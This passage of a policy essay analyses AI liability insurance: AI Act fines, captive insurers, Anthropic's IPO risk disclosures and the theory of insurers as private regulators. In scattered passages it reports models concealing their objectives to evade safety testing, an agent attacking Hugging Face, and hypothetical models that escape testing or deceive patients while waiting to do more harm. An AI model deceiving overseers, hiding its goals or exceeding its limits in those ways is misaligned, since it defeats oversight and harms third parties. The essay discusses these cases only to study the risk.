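| Breach | Maximum fine | Frontier developer, €60 billion turnover | Deployer, €200 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% | €4.2 billion | €35 million |
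| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €1.8 billion | €15 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €600 million | €7.5 million |

The fixed amounts make the limits proportionally harsher for the deployer, whose maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 17.5% of its turnover, compared with 7% for the developer. The developer's fine would be far too large for the current market to insure, since even €1.8 billion is more than 30 times the highest published limit for AI cover.

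Many policies cover fines only "where insurable by law". The AI Act does not specify whether its fines are insurable, so courts must decide under national law. The closest precedent is probably the EU's data protection fines. In *The Price of Data Security* (2018), the law firm DLA Piper and the broker Aon concluded that companies could generally insure these fines in only two of 30 European countries, Finland and Norway. Companies could not insure them in 20, including France, Italy and Spain, and the law was unclear in the other eight.

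In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority bars the firms it regulates from insuring against its fines, though they can insure their defence costs. The Court of Appeal was similarly strict in *Safeway v. Twigger* (2010). The supermarket chain Safeway had agreed to pay a penalty for price-fixing and tried to recover it from the directors and employees involved, who had liability insurance. The court held that the penalty was Safeway's own responsibility, so the company could not pass the cost on.

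American law on insuring payments to regulators varies by state and can depend on what a payment is for. In *J.P. Morgan Securities v. Vigilant* (2021), New York's highest court considered $140 million that the investment bank Bear Stearns had paid to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The policy excluded penalties, but the court held that the payment was not a penalty because it reflected the profits of the bank's customers and went towards compensating investors. An AI developer that settles with a regulator therefore has a reason to maximize the share of the payment described as compensation.

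A ban on insuring fines helps deter developers from breaking the rules, because they must pay any fines themselves. But, as with AI exclusions, it also means that no insurer checks their safeguards.

### When lower regulatory risk means less safety

A regulatory-risk score measures the danger that governments pose to a company, which can rise while the danger that the company poses to everyone else falls. Suppose a country starts requiring safety tests that cost a developer $30 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The public's expected losses fall by $100 million a year, but a consultancy that advises the developer could reasonably report that regulatory risk has gone up. Control Risks takes this view of the coming rules when it tells companies they will find themselves "newly constrained, exposed and regulated".

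Consultancies also warn their clients about accidents. Control Risks expects many companies to discover in 2027 that their own technology is attacking their critical systems. But a rating that combines accident and regulatory risk could improve because a country had scrapped its safety tests. Country scores are also the same for every developer in a country, however different their safeguards are. A developer can't improve its score by becoming safer, but it could do so by moving to another country or lobbying against the rules.

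A developer that expects regulators to punish dangerous conduct can still have a financial reason to invest in safety. Suppose the developer with €60 billion in turnover faces a 5% yearly chance of a €1.8 billion fine if it neglects its duties under the AI Act and a 1% chance if it meets them. Meeting them would save an expected €72 million a year, so it would be worth spending €50 million to do so. If weak enforcement reduced the 5% chance to 2%, the expected saving would fall to €18 million, less than the cost of compliance. BISI, which makes a broader version of this argument, expects companies with mature AI governance to gain an advantage over competitors, and laggards to face penalties.

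This works only if enforcement depends on how safe a company is. But *AI at scale, risk at high speed*, from the insurer QBE, predicts that enforcement will be "increasingly politicised", in which case good relations with the government might protect a company more than good safeguards would.

Anthropic's two disputes show both possibilities. The export controls followed reports of weak safeguards and ended when the company strengthened them, so a forecast of the controls would have given it a reason to strengthen its safeguards sooner. The Pentagon excluded Claude because Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic could have lowered its regulatory risk at once by removing those restrictions, but whether they make the world safer is disputed, and the court accepted that they could make Claude unreliable in a military operation.

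HSF Kramer concludes that cooperating with the government may work better than suing it. The export controls lasted 18 days, while the Pentagon case was still in court after eight months. However, the two demands were very different, because Anthropic could satisfy the Commerce Department by adding safeguards, which it had its own reasons to want, but would have had to remove some to satisfy the Pentagon.

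## What frontier developers buy and disclose

Frontier developers seldom reveal how much insurance they have. The best-known figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was working with the broker Aon. Another of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. According to Dey, who wrote about the report for Reuters, the sources did agree that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face.

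Even $300 million is six times the highest limit that sellers of AI policies advertise. A company of OpenAI's size negotiates its own insurance and usually reaches a limit that large by combining smaller amounts of cover from many insurers. No later figure for OpenAI appears to be public, nor does any comparable figure for Google, Meta or SpaceX. Those three have large businesses besides AI models, so they can pay for bigger losses themselves.

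OpenAI has published more about the insurance it wants. OpenAI's *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, a job advertisement online in June 2026, lists cyber, directors' and officers', errors and omissions, property and general liability insurance, along with "emerging AI-related exposures". Insurers are now adding AI exclusions to several of the ordinary policies on this list. Such an exclusion could remove OpenAI's cover for nearly everything it sells, whereas a furniture maker might lose cover only for one advertisement. The new employee would "establish and lead" the company's insurance function, so OpenAI apparently did not have much of one before.

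### Self-insurance and captives

A company that can't buy enough insurance can save money to cover its own losses. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside money from investors, and that Anthropic was using some of its own funds for possible settlements. The simplest method is a reserve in the company's accounts, though the company can still spend that money on other things. A more formal method is a captive, a licensed insurance company that the developer owns and that insures the developer.

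Suppose a developer puts $300 million into a captive, an insurer that it owns, and pays the captive $15 million a year for a policy with a $300 million limit. The $300 million is kept separate from the rest of the business, and a regulator in a place such as Vermont or Bermuda checks that the captive can pay its claims. The captive can cover risks that outside insurers exclude. But a $300 million claim would still cost the developer $300 million, because it owns the captive.

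The premium is a poor measure of risk for the same reason. If the captive doubled its price to $30 million, the extra $15 million would only move between the developer's own accounts, leaving tax aside. Nobody outside the company has to estimate the risk and stake money on it. The captive's directors answer to the developer, and the regulator cares whether the captive has enough money, not whether the developer's models are safe.

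When reinsurers share the risk of a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, they have a reason to ask about that company's safeguards because they lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. Suppose an AI developer's captive keeps the first $100 million of any loss and reinsurers take the next $200 million. The reinsurers' premium leaves the company for good, so if better safeguards persuaded them to cut it from $10 million to $6 million, the developer would save $4 million a year. Willing reinsurers are hard to find. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers broadly lack "enough capacity" for model providers, meaning that they will not put enough money at risk. The duties in an OpenAI job advertisement include studying whether a captive is feasible, so the company may not have had one by then.

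Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, because a developer that pays for its own losses has a strong reason to prevent them, at least until it runs out of money. But it gives up an outside insurer's interest in preventing losses across all its clients. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates this with fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the houses next door. The owner has little reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood has good reason to. Similarly, an insurer of several developers would gain if one of them found a better safeguard and the others copied it, whereas OpenAI's captive would gain only if OpenAI used it.

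### The premium beside the budget

If OpenAI's limit is $300 million and the cover costs 5% of that, a rate chosen only for illustration, the premium is $15 million a year. OpenAI's spending is harder to pin down than Anthropic's, so take a developer of Anthropic's size. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its adjusted operating costs were therefore:

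(1 − 0.11) × $16.8 billion ≈ $15 billion

The premium is a thousandth of that, or what the company spends in a little over two hours. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

| Item | Amount | Multiple of the $300 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative yearly premium | $15 million | 0.05 |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 5 |
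| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 56 |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | About $800 billion | About 2,700 |

A discount of 40%, about the largest difference that nuclear insurers have offered, would save the developer $6 million a year. That could pay for some extra testing, but it would take 140 years of such savings to offset the $840 million in sales that the developer could lose by delaying a new model. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026. Cheaper insurance was probably not one of its reasons.

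The 5% rate could easily be wrong, but even a 20% rate would give a premium of only $60 million, or about nine hours of spending. The coverage limit matters more. Trout and colleagues' estimate implies that the largest deployments will need at most $5 billion of cover. At that limit, a 5% rate would give a premium of $250 million, and a 40% discount would save the developer $100 million a year. That saving is still less than 0.2% of the developer's yearly costs, but a safety team could do a lot with it.

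### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed more about itself on October 26, 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its initial public offering. Nearly a third of the 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any one insurer, and possibly the whole industry, can cover. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks insurers may lack the expertise as well as the capacity. Investors could add capacity by supplying more capital within months if the price were attractive, but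 that capital would not help insurers work out what the price should be.

Other disclosures concern less dramatic, more likely losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, highlights the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover, uncapped indemnities, and the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance.

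Anthropic's settlement with authors who sued over its use of their books, which EconoFact calls the largest copyright settlement in history, shows how hard such a loss is to price. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a jury could in theory have awarded more than $70 billion. An underwriter assessing Anthropic a few years earlier would have had to consider losses anywhere from nothing to $70 billion, and would have needed to ask where the company got its books. Insurers also commonly refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing.

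A $300 million policy would have paid at most a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Anthropic could afford the rest, since the full settlement was about eight days of revenue at its recent rate.

AI developers commonly give business customers an indemnity, a promise to pay their losses if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. If 2,000 customers each faced a $1 million claim over the same model, a developer with uncapped indemnities would owe $2 billion. Indemnities help the customers' insurers by moving losses to the developer, which may have much less insurance for them. Liability policies often exclude obligations that exist only because of a contract, so the developer's own insurer may not cover these losses.

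Directors' and officers' insurance normally becomes more expensive when a company goes public, because shareholders can sue if the share price falls. Directors care about this insurance because their own savings may be at risk without it, so an insurer that required better safeguards as a condition of cover might have more influence than the premium suggests. But the insurer worries most about a misleading statement followed by a fall in the share price. Harm to third parties matters to it mainly if that harm leads to a lawsuit against the directors.

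Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing also warns that the Pentagon dispute could damage the company's reputation however the courts decide, and could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. If those included more indemnities, a political dispute would increase Anthropic's uninsured losses.

Anthropic's warning about testing may be the most useful safety disclosure for an underwriter. The company said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". An insurer that sets prices from test results should therefore expect those results to become less reliable. Anthropic's models also write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. A model that misbehaved in that work could weaken the safeguards on later models,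 and an insurer that tested only the finished product might never find out.

Underwriters also want to know who controls a company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. However, Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". An underwriter might reasonably give Anthropic some credit for this structure, but not a large discount on its premium.

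### Why the warnings reveal less than they seem to

American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks of buying them. If a company leaves out an important risk and the share price falls, investors can sue, and after a public offering they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A company that warned them has a good defence, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

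A company can issue such a warning without giving a probability. Anthropic would have had good legal reasons to warn of a catastrophe whether it thought the yearly chance was one in a million or one in ten. The warning alone should therefore hardly change an underwriter's estimate.

A company has less freedom when it describes past events. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), an appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, which had left its general privacy warnings unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. The court reasoned that a warning about what might happen could mislead investors if it had already happened. Underwriters can therefore learn more from Anthropic's specific disclosures, such as those about the partly uninsured settlement and the models that hide their objectives, than from its general warning about humanity.

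The lawyers have reasons to list every danger, but the company also wants to sell shares. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down the danger "quite a lot". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An underwriter can't do much with that figure either, because it has no time limit and no one would be left to make or pay a claim.

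Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects instead that Anthropic describes harm to other people only where it could become a cost to Anthropic. For example, the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document about risks to the public, and suggests checking the prospectus against a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in collaboration with Oxfam. A liability insurer would have little use for the missing information, because it pays only for harm that becomes its customer's legal responsibility. But the omission is a problem for anyone who hopes that insurance prices will reflect all the harm AI does.

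OpenAI started the same process in June 2026 by confidentially submitting a draft prospectus, and said it had not decided when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A company can keep the draft private while regulators review it, but must publish the filing at least 15 days before its main round of investor meetings. Underwriters could then compare the two companies' indemnities and uninsured losses.

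### How the insurance industry reacted

Liberty's cyber chief called Anthropic's warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). Law360's headline, *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market*, went further. The warning about capacity should not have surprised insurers, since Kalinich had said much the same a year earlier, but it was new for a developer to say it in a document for which investors could sue.

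The warning may matter more in court. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, expects plaintiffs to cite the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and OpenAI disputes this point in the Florida State shooting case. A developer that has described a danger in detail to its investors will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen it. Anthropic appears to recognise this, because it warns that its own statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The warning that protects the company against shareholders' claims could therefore help an injured person win damages, which a liability insurer might have to pay.

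Deployers' insurers could be affected too. A plaintiff might argue that a bank using Claude had read the same warnings and should have supervised the model more closely. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* finds that no policy wording specifies whether the developer or the deployer is liable when an agent exceeds its intended limits and harms someone else. Standard cyber policies are written for mistakes made by a person or company, so they are poorly suited to an agent that breaks into another company on its own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

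### What an underwriter could learn elsewhere

An insurer can ask a developer for confidential information before offering cover, but studying the answers closely may not be worth the expense. Suppose twelve insurers each provide $25 million of a $300 million limit. At a 5% premium, each collects $1.25 million a year, and a team of experts able to examine a frontier model properly might cost most of that. One insurer usually leads the negotiation of terms and the others largely follow. Evidence that someone else has already paid for is therefore especially valuable to insurers.

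Developers' own risk reports are one possible source of information for underwriters, though the developer decides what to leave out of the public version. If a report concludes that a model's risk is low, an underwriter should ask why. Good safeguards might still work at the end of a one-year policy. But if the risk is low only because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm, that could change within months, because the developer is spending billions of dollars to make its models more capable.

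Outside evaluators could provide some of the missing information. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept evaluators embedded in the company, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has asked for mandatory checks on AI. An insurer would benefit only if the developer let it see the evaluators' findings. Even then, findings about catastrophic risks would not help the insurer price copyright suits or wrongful-death claims, which it is much more likely to face.

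If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, they will create the same conflict of interest as bond issuers do when they pay for their own ratings. Insurers could reduce this problem by refusing to cover a developer that won't show them the evaluators' full findings. But insurers have little leverage when the cover they can offer is worth less than two days of a developer's revenue.

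## When a premium can make a developer safer: the economic theory

Insurance can make accidents more or less likely. An insured company has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. But its insurer now stands to lose money from an accident, and may know more about preventing one than the company does. Economists and lawyers have long argued about which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between frontier developers and deployers.

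### Insurers as private regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers already do much of what a safety regulator does, and sometimes do it better. An insurer inspects its customers, charges careful ones less and turns away the worst. It investigates who was at fault after an accident, much as a court would, and it loses money if it misjudges the danger, which a government inspector does not.

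The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* compares a premium that varies with safety to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. A regulator has to decide whether every building needs sprinklers, whereas an insurer can cut the premium by the amount sprinklers reduce its losses and let each owner decide whether they are worth the cost. Discounts can also reward precautions that protect other people. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for owners who fit Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars, because it deters thieves from stealing other people's cars too.

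Insurers have a reason to do this work because, once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss it prevents. The insurer with 1,000 policies charges $14,300 for each and has an expected loss of $10,000 on each. If it found a way to halve the risk the day after selling them, its expected profit would rise by $5,000 per policy.

The gain might not last. If rivals copied the method, the premium would fall to about $7,100, and the 30% of it that covers the insurer's expenses and profit would fall from $4,300 to $2,100. Insurers as a group may therefore earn more if a risk persists than if they eliminate it. *The Dark Side of Insurance* raises the concern that some might act to increase risk, and points out that cyber insurers who pay ransoms help fund more attacks.

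Critics of the private-regulator idea, led by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, think insurers prevent far fewer losses than its supporters claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists some of the failures they cite: insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, failed to cooperate on safety, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. The critics also argue that much of what insurers call loss prevention only repairs the damage insurance itself does to incentives.

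### What insurance takes away and puts back

The critics are right that insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a developer rich enough to pay for any accident has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and could halve that chance for $3 million a year. Without insurance, it would take the precaution, because doing so would cut its expected losses by $5 million a year. With full insurance at a premium that didn't depend on its precautions, it would have no financial reason to spend the $3 million.

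The insurer could restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $5 million for a developer that takes the precaution, but this would only make the developer as careful as it was without insurance. If the insurer could verify only half of the improvement, and so cut the premium by only $2.5 million, the developer would skip the precaution and the public would be worse off than without the policy.

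Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, measures the result as a "net regulatory effect":

net effect = losses the insurer prevents − extra losses from moral hazard

The effect can be positive only if something was already making the company too careless. For example, it might not know which precautions work, or it might be judgment-proof.

### A $100 million precaution

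Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. For $100 million a year, it could halve that chance. The precaution would save society an expected

0.0005 × $500 billion = $250 million a year,

so it is well worth the money. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected saving is only

0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million a year.

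It would be $75 million a year better off without the precaution. Studies of environmental accidents, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling companies, have found strong evidence that companies behave this way.

Now suppose the developer buys a liability policy with a $1 billion limit. The precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payment by

0.0005 × $1 billion = $0.5 million a year,

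which is the largest discount the insurer could justify. (It would save nothing on capital, because a disaster would still cost it the full $1 billion.) The policy creates no moral hazard for this disaster, since the developer would still lose everything it owns. It just makes very little difference.

| Policy limit | Largest justified discount | Developer's total saving from the precaution | Would it spend $100 million? |
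|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | $25 million | No |
| $1 billion | $0.5 million | $25.5 million | No |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $35 million | No |
| $150 billion | $75 million | $100 million | Breaks even |
| $500 billion | $250 million | $250 million | Yes |

In the last row, the insurer pays for everything, so the developer's own assets are safe and its only incentive to take the precaution is the premium discount. The expected loss is $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it. If the insurer passed on the difference, the developer would spend $100 million on the precaution to get the discount. But the developer would not choose to buy this policy, because it would pay at least $500 million a year to remove its own expected loss of $50 million. Supporters of the idea therefore usually want to make such insurance compulsory.

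No insurer could sell the policy anyway, because it would need $500 billion available to pay the claim, nearly 40% of the capital of the US property and casualty industry. If investors wanted an 8% annual return, that capital would cost $40 billion a year, 80 times the expected loss. A disaster of this size would probably also trigger claims on many of the insurer's other policies. Trout puts the practical limit on coverage at about $20 billion, which a company could reach only by combining several of the largest policies insurers write.

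*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) analyses another remedy, barring companies from a risky activity unless they have enough assets to pay for the harm it could cause. According to Trout, theorists disagree about which remedy is better, and the answer may depend on whether a company has more control over how likely an accident is or how bad it is. Both remedies are limited here, because few companies have $500 billion in assets.

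The example may make developers look more careless than they are. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, economists whom Trout cites, point out that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its assets. If investors valued the developer at $500 billion, the precaution would save them an expected $250 million a year, the same as it saves society. A highly valued developer may therefore be more careful than its balance sheet suggests. But a company that worries more about running out of money than about being sued may be even less careful than an ordinary judgment-proof one. A cash-rich developer such as Anthropic probably has more to fear from a disaster than a startup with a few months of funding does.

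### Five conditions for a useful premium

A premium can make a company safer only if the company is liable for the harm it causes and its policy limit is large compared with that harm. The insurer must also be able to see how careful the company is and set its price accordingly, and the company must respond to that price.

| Condition | Frontier developer | Deployer, such as a bank with a chatbot |
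|---|---|---|
| It is liable | Uncertain, especially for catastrophes | Usually, for its own chatbot's mistakes |
| The limit is large compared with the harm | Not for catastrophes | Usually |
| The insurer can observe care | Only with costly inside access | Partly, though tests miss rare failures |
| The price varies with care | Unknown, because the terms are private | Somewhat, but size and industry matter too |
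| It responds to the price | Hardly at all to a discount | Yes, if it knows the discount in advance |

These conditions multiply, so several partial failures can destroy the signal. Suppose courts would hold the developer liable for the $500 billion disaster only half the time, the policy limit is $1 billion, and the insurer can verify half of the improvement. The precaution is worth $250 million a year to society, but the developer's discount would be:

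$250 million × 1/2 × 1/500 × 1/2 = $125,000 a year

Developers must be liable for harm before premiums can make them safer, because an insurer has no reason to charge for harm that its customer will never pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans for frontier AI, warns that insurance will probably not work without liability. If victims can't sue a developer, the cost falls on their own health, life and property insurers, whose premiums the developer doesn't pay.

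Even when victims can sue, they usually have to prove negligence. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the standard safety tests, but not whether the developer should have released the model at all. The developer's insurer would then have good reason to lower the premium for running standard tests, but little reason to lower it for delaying the release.

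Clear liability seems to help insurers concentrate on safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of American employers, who became responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s whether or not they were at fault. Insurers sent inspectors and engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But factories were modernising anyway, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

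A developer may care more about keeping its insurance than about getting a lower premium. Trout notes that large business customers practically require AI developers to have general liability and cyber policies. An insurer that refused to renew a policy until the developer restored a safeguard would therefore threaten sales worth far more than the premium. The threat works only if other insurers would also refuse and customers would not accept cover from the developer's own captive insurer.

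CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) seems to overstate the power that refusals have had over AI deployers so far when it argues that, for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Trout and colleagues report that about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of worries about errors, but business spending on frontier AI still grew by more than 300% in 2025.

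Deployers meet more of the five conditions than developers do, but they need insurers' help less. The bank whose chatbot makes $200,000 of mistakes a year would pay $60,000 for a filter that halved them, even without insurance. A discount can do little more than preserve that incentive. An insurer can add knowledge, because it may see claims from hundreds of banks and learn which filters work. A frontier developer has much weaker incentives to prevent a catastrophe, but insurers are less able to strengthen those incentives.

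### What can distort the price

Some harm will never appear in a premium because no court will attribute it to the company that helped cause it. For example, Weil thinks nobody could sue over an AI system that spread misinformation during an election. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he also considers a developer that helps its competitors catch up, prompting other developers to hurry and take less care. If a rival's rushed model causes a disaster, the victims may be able to sue the rival but not the developer that set off the race.

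Annual policies discourage insurers from making long-term investments in a customer's safety. Suppose an insurer could spend $10 million on better monitoring for a developer, which would reduce expected claims by $2 million a year. If there is a 30% chance each year that the developer will switch to another insurer, the insurer can expect to save only about $6.7 million in total ($2 million ÷ 0.3). Individual underwriters may be even more short-sighted, since they can win business now and leave the claims to their successors.

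An annual premium can correct short-term thinking inside a developer. A manager who expects to leave in three years may ignore a disaster that is likely to happen once in a thousand years, but will notice a premium that goes up next January.

Competition between insurers can help or harm safety. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that an insurer that finds cheap precautions can charge less and win customers. But suppose it costs $5,000 to assess a customer, and the assessment identifies a $2,000 safeguard that cuts expected claims by $4,000. The safeguard saves a net $2,000, which is less than the cost of the assessment, so a rival that skips the assessment can charge less. If the safeguard cut claims by $10,000, the insurer that did the assessment could charge less. Even then, rivals could start requiring the same safeguard without paying to discover it.

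Insurers also want to reduce claims, which doesn't always reduce harm. Suppose $1 million spent on lawyers would halve an insurer's expected payments, while $1 million on safeguards would reduce them by a quarter. The insurer would choose the lawyers, although they make nobody safer. Cyber insurers have sometimes hired lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings, even with the hacked company, so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence.

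Finally, a company may take less care if it expects the government to rescue it, a problem economists call charity hazard. If the developer with $50 billion in assets thought it had a 50% chance of a full bailout after the disaster, its expected saving from the precaution would fall from $25 million a year to $12.5 million. A government could charge developers for this protection in advance, but it would have the same difficulty as insurers in estimating the probabilities.

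### Trout's case for insuring developers

Trout's December 2025 framework looks for the accidents where companies' own incentives are worst, because insurers have the most to add there. It divides accidents by their size and by whether the victims are customers:

| | Victims are customers | Victims are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A chatbot gives someone bad advice | A model reproduces copyrighted text |
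| Rare, and over $100 million | A coding agent's bug shuts down a major technology platform | A model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes |

Trout sees the most potential in the bottom right-hand corner. Customers can punish a company for unsafe products by leaving, but outsiders can't. Companies also learn quickly from small weekly accidents but tend to neglect disasters they have never experienced. Trout's example of an escaping model was still hypothetical before the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face.

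Judgment-proofness matters less in this framework than in the $500 billion example, because Trout considers only losses of up to about $20 billion, the most that insurers could cover. In mid-2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, but that smaller developers probably could not. He thought Anthropic might be an exception, and it now has more than five times that amount in cash. So insurers could make the richest developers safer only by correcting some other problem.

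One candidate is safety research, which benefits competitors as well as the company that pays for it. Suppose a $100 million research project would reduce expected losses by $30 million at each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone. An insurer covering all five would save $150 million and should fund it, but one covering only two would save $60 million and should not.

Developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and a similar accident involving AI could hurt every AI developer. Each developer benefits when the others spend more on preventing one, so each has a reason to leave that spending to the others.

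Developers may also be overconfident. If several developers each estimate how dangerous a new model would be, the first to release it has probably underestimated the danger, even if their estimates are right on average. An insurer could provide a second opinion backed by its own money. But most insurers have hardly begun to model AI catastrophes, so their opinion might not be any better yet.

In the framework, insurers have a much smaller role in slowing the race between developers. Trout acknowledges that if insurers only charged fair premiums, developers would face "the same cost-benefit tradeoff as before". A developer that would lose $840 million in sales by delaying a model would still lose it. To change the outcome, an insurer would have to fund research, set minimum standards or refuse cover. Trout expects this to provide a minimum level of safety rather than the ideal level.

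This argument depends on an unusual insurer that specialises in AI catastrophes and covers most of the major developers. Trout would prefer a mutual insurer, but doubts that one will form unless governments intervene. He completed the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Even $20 billion of insurance would leave most of a $500 billion disaster unpaid. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured holding companies responsible for catastrophes after they happen over enforcing rules before any harm occurs. Weil objects that nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, and that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

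Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes charging developers earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Weil imagines an AI system that deceives patients to recruit them for a drug trial. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. Under his proposal, they would receive compensation for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked by releasing a model willing to deceive people. A model willing to wait might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

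Weil would also apply strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American courts already apply it to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. A third element, described in Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, is an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

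S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the part of the expected harm from the developer's decision that no court could make the developer pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is related to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve that kind of injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

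The developer in the running example could pay $50 billion of a $500 billion disaster, leaving $450 billion unpaid. The disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, so N is $450 million for one year of operation. If the developer's model was expected to cause $10 million of ordinary injuries that year, a plaintiff with $1 million of injuries and an average connection to the catastrophic risk would receive $45 million in punitive damages.

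If courts could apply the formula accurately, it would fully correct the developer's incentive. The $100 million precaution would cut expected punitive damages by $225 million a year and the developer's own expected loss by $25 million, for a total of $250 million, which is exactly what the precaution is worth to society. If insurers covered the punitive damages, which some American states do not allow, their premiums could reflect the catastrophic risk even though they would never have to pay for the catastrophe itself.

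The proposal depends on there being enough near misses. If there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, the developer would have about one a year and would owe $450 million for each. If there were only 10, it would have one a century and would owe $45 billion, almost everything it has. If there were only one, it would owe $450 billion and couldn't pay. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models before release, much as they approve drugs.

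Developers might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a model not to deceive patients in drug trials while leaving it prone to deceive people elsewhere. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says it is why the formula must give heavy weight to how closely an injury is connected to the larger risk. But nobody yet knows how courts would measure that connection.

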